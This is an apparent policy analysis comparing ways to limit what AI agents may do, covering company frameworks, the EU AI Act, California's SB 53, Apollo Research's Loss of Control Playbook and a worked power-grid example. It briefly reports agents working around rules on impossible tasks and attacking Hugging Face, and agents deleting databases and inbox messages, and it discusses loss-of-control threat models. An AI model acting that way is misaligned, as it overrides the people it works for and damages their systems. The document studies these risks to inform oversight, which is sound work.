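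OpenAI has since extended this approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, use inside the company and use by customers, so OpenAI's protections now depend on where a model is used as well as what it can do.

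Anthropic plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include controls that even a company's chief executive could not easily bypass. Anthropic hasn't promised to meet those recommendations unless its competitors do.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause in release protects the public from misuse of a new model, but it does not by itself limit what the company's own agents may do with one. Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers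 train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back. Inside the company, that risk also depends on what developers let the model access.

### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's insider risks

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) is also based on capabilities. It counts even loss of control as a capability, defined as a model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct it or shut it down.

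In September 2026 Microsoft took a different approach in a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

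The code would apply to weak and strong models alike, so it avoids the problem of choosing a threshold. But it tries to shape how a model tends to behave, and a model can understand a rule without following it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Many of those agents had impossible tasks, the situation in which a rule to fail rather than cheat matters most. Training models to follow that rule under such pressure would be valuable, but until Microsoft can do so, it still needs limits that hold even if a model ignores the rule.

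In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Under his proposal, an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

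Companies already do much of this for employees, for example by not letting one accountant both approve and pay an invoice. The same approach to AI would cover the city's ambulance model, which would not trigger any capability threshold.

The comparison with employees has limits. An agent works faster than an accountant and can act before anyone can stop it, so a company would also need automatic spending caps and delays. Nadella's proposal also leaves much of the work to customers, some of whom will leave old tokens in place, as PocketOS did. It offers little protection against someone seeking a model's help to make a biological weapon, because the model can provide that help without access to a company's systems.

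## Laws and guidance that look at an AI system's powers

The EU's AI Act lists ranking a city's ambulance calls as a high-risk use. The law applies because of the job, however capable the model is, so it covers even a modest model, which none of the companies' frameworks would cover. Lawmakers have also regulated models by their abilities or the computing power used to train them. The EU does both, regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025).

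Grading AI systems by use comes closer to grading them by authority, but systems with the same use can have different authority. For example, two ambulance services can use the same model for the same job, with one letting it send vehicles and the other only letting it make suggestions.

### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The high-risk uses in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits, along with safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. A separate rule covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The provider, the Act's term for a developer, must manage the system's risks, test and document it, and make sure it keeps logs.

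*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must know about the tendency to trust machines too much. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary skill, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action.

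This requires more than seating somebody at a console, which in Hawley's experience was enough to satisfy the military's rule on "positive human control". It would still be hard to comply with if the overseer, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, had a minute to decide and no second source of information.

The Act would not cover a Patriot battery, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging or Knight Capital's router, even though a more sophisticated program for reclaiming benefits would count as high-risk.

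In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The rules for the listed uses had been due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

| Part of the Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| First bans on unacceptable uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| EU powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
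| Listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, listed systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must make their systems comply by August 2030. A private company therefore has a reason to install a system early and change it as little as possible.

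### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data. Heavier duties, including safety testing and incident reports, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and may consider how autonomous they are and what tools they have access to.

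A common estimate of the computation in training is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a fourteenth of the EU's threshold. The result is the same whether the model helps with homework or controls a power station.

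The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and includes loss of control, which it defines as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies must consider sources of risk such as the level of human oversight and a model's access to tools, computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure. They should test the model with tools like those it will have in use.

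Although risk assessments under the Code take account of a system's access, the Code requires companies to define their levels of acceptable risk in terms of capabilities, much as the companies' own frameworks do. Other measures are optional.

The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is sound. The people assigned these responsibilities oversee how the company handles risk rather than what a model does.

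Enforcement began recently. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) dates the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models to August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### SB 53 and three proposals in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also focuses on developers. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

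SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the deletion of PocketOS's database would not qualify. The law covers a developer's own use of its agents, where the developer sets the permissions, but it does not limit what customers allow a model to do.

In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still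 a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

All three focus on frontier models, so they would probably not cover a utility that gave a small model too much control. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing permissions, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Those actions depend partly on what customers let a model do, so developers would have a reason to make dangerous permissions harder to grant.

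### Why Apollo Research starts with permissions

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, Apollo Research, November 2025) makes the most developed case for assessing what people let an AI system do. They accept that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal", but argue that nobody can yet build a usable one for loss of control.

Researchers disagree about which abilities a system would need. For example, the International AI Safety Report includes persuasion and hacking, while the EU's Code includes a system's resistance to having its goals changed, which is more a tendency than an ability. Researchers also disagree about what each ability consists of, such as whether surviving without human help requires a system to be able to copy itself.

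Even with agreement on which abilities matter, someone would still have to decide how much of each is too much. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind had one for speeding up AI progress. Neither measured how close a model was to escaping control. Separate thresholds can also miss combinations of abilities. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and persuasion might stay below both thresholds and still be able to talk an employee into opening a system that it then breaks into.

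This is a good reason not to rely on capability thresholds alone, but it doesn't justify abandoning capability tests. Stix and colleagues call their approach complementary, and a rough test can still show that one model needs tighter limits than another.

They also try to clarify what loss of control means. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, but only 12 had outcomes concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They call the smallest events, such as the Replit agent's deletion of a customer's database, "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control causes at least about $1.4 billion in damage, but people can eventually contain it. They adapted that threshold from an American assessment of national risks. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. The damage estimates are very rough, and the scenarios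 come from what people have chosen to write about, so the counts don't show which outcome is more likely.

### Context, affordances and permissions

The Playbook's assessment starts with the deployment context, meaning where a system works and what it does there. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a military environment, but its mistakes matter much less than those of a targeting system. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could spread before people have time to respond. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, many military uses and AI research itself as high-stakes. The deployer should assume that the system will fail at some point, and work out how it could fail and how a failure could spread to other systems. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

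For each affordance, the deployer asks whether the job needs it and what else it would allow. For instance, a connection that lets an agent create cloud accounts might also let it obtain more computing power or raise its own privileges.

Permissions then restrict what the system may do with the affordances that remain. The deployer grants only the permissions the job needs and weighs each one against the loss of human oversight it brings. The deployer should also consider whether the system could persuade people to give it more affordances or permissions.

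The Playbook uses the example of an e-mail assistant that can read and send messages, see a calendar, use the internet and open the user's files. The assistant doesn't need internet access to do its job, and it can archive messages instead of deleting them. Its other access can also be narrowed, so it might see when the user is busy but not why, and attach files from only one folder. Removing its ability to delete messages would have prevented the deletions in Summer Yue's inbox, whatever happened to her instruction.

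Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will hold indefinitely, so they expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a malfunction could cause loss of control. They think such a malfunction would almost certainly happen eventually.

The meaning of "eventually" here depends on the annual chance of disaster, which Stix and colleagues don't estimate. If that chance were 0.1%, the total chance would be about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000 years. Their argument therefore supports building further safeguards but doesn't show how soon people will need them.

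### Singapore's guidance and a parts list for agents

Singapore's government published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to choose suitable tasks, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and decide in advance which actions need human approval. The Playbook gives similar advice, but Singapore's framework is meant for ordinary business use as well as for disasters.

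*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduces a more detailed method, the Agentic Risk and Capability framework. Two of the three researchers work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. In the framework, a "capability" is an action that an agent can carry out with its tools, such as making payments or running code. This meaning is closer to access than to intelligence. An organisation identifies these actions, looks up the associated risks, scores each risk from one to five for impact and likelihood, and applies safeguards to those above its chosen thresholds.

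Khoo and colleagues tried the method on two imaginary agents. A research assistant that searches the web had 38 possible risks, of which 10 passed the thresholds and led to 17 safeguards. An agent that builds and deploys web apps had 48 possible risks, of which 25 passed. The second agent can do more, but its owner also set a lower threshold for likelihood, so the difference between 10 and 25 can't be attributed to wider access alone. The researchers leave checking the risks and safeguards against real evidence to future work.

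*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) adapts the bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. An ordinary list might show that an agent includes a web browser, but not whether the agent may send an e-mail without approval. The adapted version records the agent's tools, logins, memory, need for approval, logs and emergency stop.

They described 13 open-source agents this way and found that seven combined considerable autonomy with powerful tools. They then made 33 changes to the files, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software classified every change correctly. That result is unsurprising, because each change altered a field that the software was built to compare. The software can't detect a permission that nobody declared, such as the forgotten token at PocketOS.

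The risk scores were less reliable. Two scoring methods ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave them the same risk label only 46% of the time. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the scores to decide what to review first, not to certify an agent as safe.

### A modest model on the power grid

Suppose a regional electricity company uses a model with 8 billion parameters to switch the power to groups of customers off and on. The model can switch 500 megawatts of demand, but on a normal day it needs to switch at most 50. It is far too small to fall under SB 53 or the EU's rules on systemic risk.

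Stix and colleagues value electricity lost in a long outage at $10,000 or more per megawatt-hour. At that value, if the model wrongly disconnects everything it can reach for two hours, the cost is

500 MW × 2 hours × $10,000 = $10 million.

If the control system instead lets the model disconnect only 50 MW and reconnects customers after half an hour, the cost falls to

50 MW × 0.5 hours × $10,000 = $250,000.

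The limits make the loss 40 times smaller without improving the model. Neither figure includes losses from a failure that spreads. The cost of losing 25,000 MW, about what mainland Spain was using just before its blackout in April 2025, would exceed the Playbook's $1.4 billion threshold in under six hours.

Whether the EU treats an AI system used in critical infrastructure as high-risk depends on draft guidelines, which are not binding and are due to be finalised by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded. McCann FitzGerald says a system is high-risk under this category only if it is a safety component, it helps to manage or operate infrastructure such as the electricity supply, and its deployer is an organisation that the government has designated as critical. The same model deployed by a company without that designation would not qualify.

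A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure. In its draft examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic. A tool that warns of an outage while a human operator switches the loads is also not high-risk, partly because the tool doesn't act by itself. These examples suggest the company's model would be high-risk if it switched loads to prevent outages.

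If the system switched the same loads only to save money, it might not count as high-risk, because the draft excludes systems that only optimise cost or performance. Yet a wrong command would disconnect the same customers. The draft is also hard to apply to systems that only advise. It counts an anomaly-detection tool as high-risk if the tool supports decisions about load distribution, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check.

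| Question | Loss of Control Playbook | EU AI Act, with the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model need special care? | Yes, because it controls critical infrastructure | Yes, if it protects the grid and the company has the critical designation |
| What may it connect to? | Only what the job needs, so probably not the internet or the settings of safety equipment | No fixed list; the provider must manage the risks |
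| How much may it switch? | The minimum for the job, here 50 MW | No fixed amount |
| What must people do? | Weigh each permission against the loss of oversight, and repeat the assessment | Oversee the system, with the ability to override and stop it |
| Is this compulsory? | No | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for new systems |

The Playbook's instructions are more useful to the company, but only the Act is legally binding. The Act may also fail to cover a later change in permissions. If the company installs the model in 2026 to give advice and lets it switch loads in 2028, regulators will have to decide whether that is a significant change in design. Mills notes that if the company bought the model from someone else and changed its use to a high-risk one, it would also take on the provider's duties.

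### Keeping up with changing permissions

An assessment describes an agent's permissions on the day of the assessment, but an employee can connect a new tool the next morning. If permissions change once a day and the company reviews them every 90 days, the agent will have about 45 unreviewed changes at any time, on average. The company could use Dutta and Moharir's comparison to check each change before it takes effect, if someone declares the change.

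More reviews will not help if people can't keep up with them. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) argues that agents produce changes faster than organisations can examine them. He adds that delegating to software differs from delegating to a colleague, who can answer questions and bear responsibility, and who usually admits to being unsure. When an agent approves something, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has decided who is. An enforced limit is more durable than a review here, because a control system that blocks any attempt to disconnect more than 50 MW will keep doing so however many tools the agent acquires.

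Many deployers lack the skill to set such limits, and some lack the incentive. Suppose that removing human approval saves the electricity company $200,000 a year but adds a 1% annual chance of a $50 million blackout. The expected cost of the blackout is $500,000 a year, so the change is a net loss overall. But if customers bear 90% of the damage, the company's share of that cost is only $50,000, and it gains $150,000 a year.

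One remedy is to put the duty on whoever controls the connection, as Rule 15c3-5 does with brokers. The supplier of the grid's control system could build in a limit that its customers can't easily remove. The supplier would still need to know how much switching each customer's job requires, and common methods for setting such permissions are not yet well developed. More than 20 specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked better permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the ways to improve AI security. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

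### Small grants that add up

A limit that is safe for one system may not be safe for hundreds. Suppose 600 small companies each let an AI model switch 5 MW. Together the models control

600 × 5 MW = 3,000 MW,

which is the largest sudden loss that the grid of continental Europe keeps reserves to cover. If all 600 use the same model and a faulty update makes it switch everything at once, they could use up those reserves in moments.

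The Playbook's checklist covers failures that spread between connected systems, but even a company in this example that follows it carefully can't see what the other 599 have allowed. The EU's high-risk rules might not apply to any of the companies if none has the critical designation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, but these models never communicate. Someone who can see the whole grid, such as its operator or regulator, would have to add up the permissions and cap the total.

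### The cost of limits

Tight limits also prevent useful actions. If a power station fails and the grid must shed 300 MW within seconds, a model that is allowed to shed only 50 MW can't do enough, and a person can't approve the rest in time. A model that needs approval for every routine change may save so little work that the company stops using it, or starts approving everything.

Limiting an AI system's powers has less of a downside when something else can do the job. Electricity grids already use simple relays that automatically disconnect customers when the supply's frequency falls too far. These relays have a great deal of authority and almost no intelligence, but engineers set and test their rules in advance. With the relays handling emergencies, the company could limit its AI model to 50 MW and lose little beyond some savings on unusually busy days.
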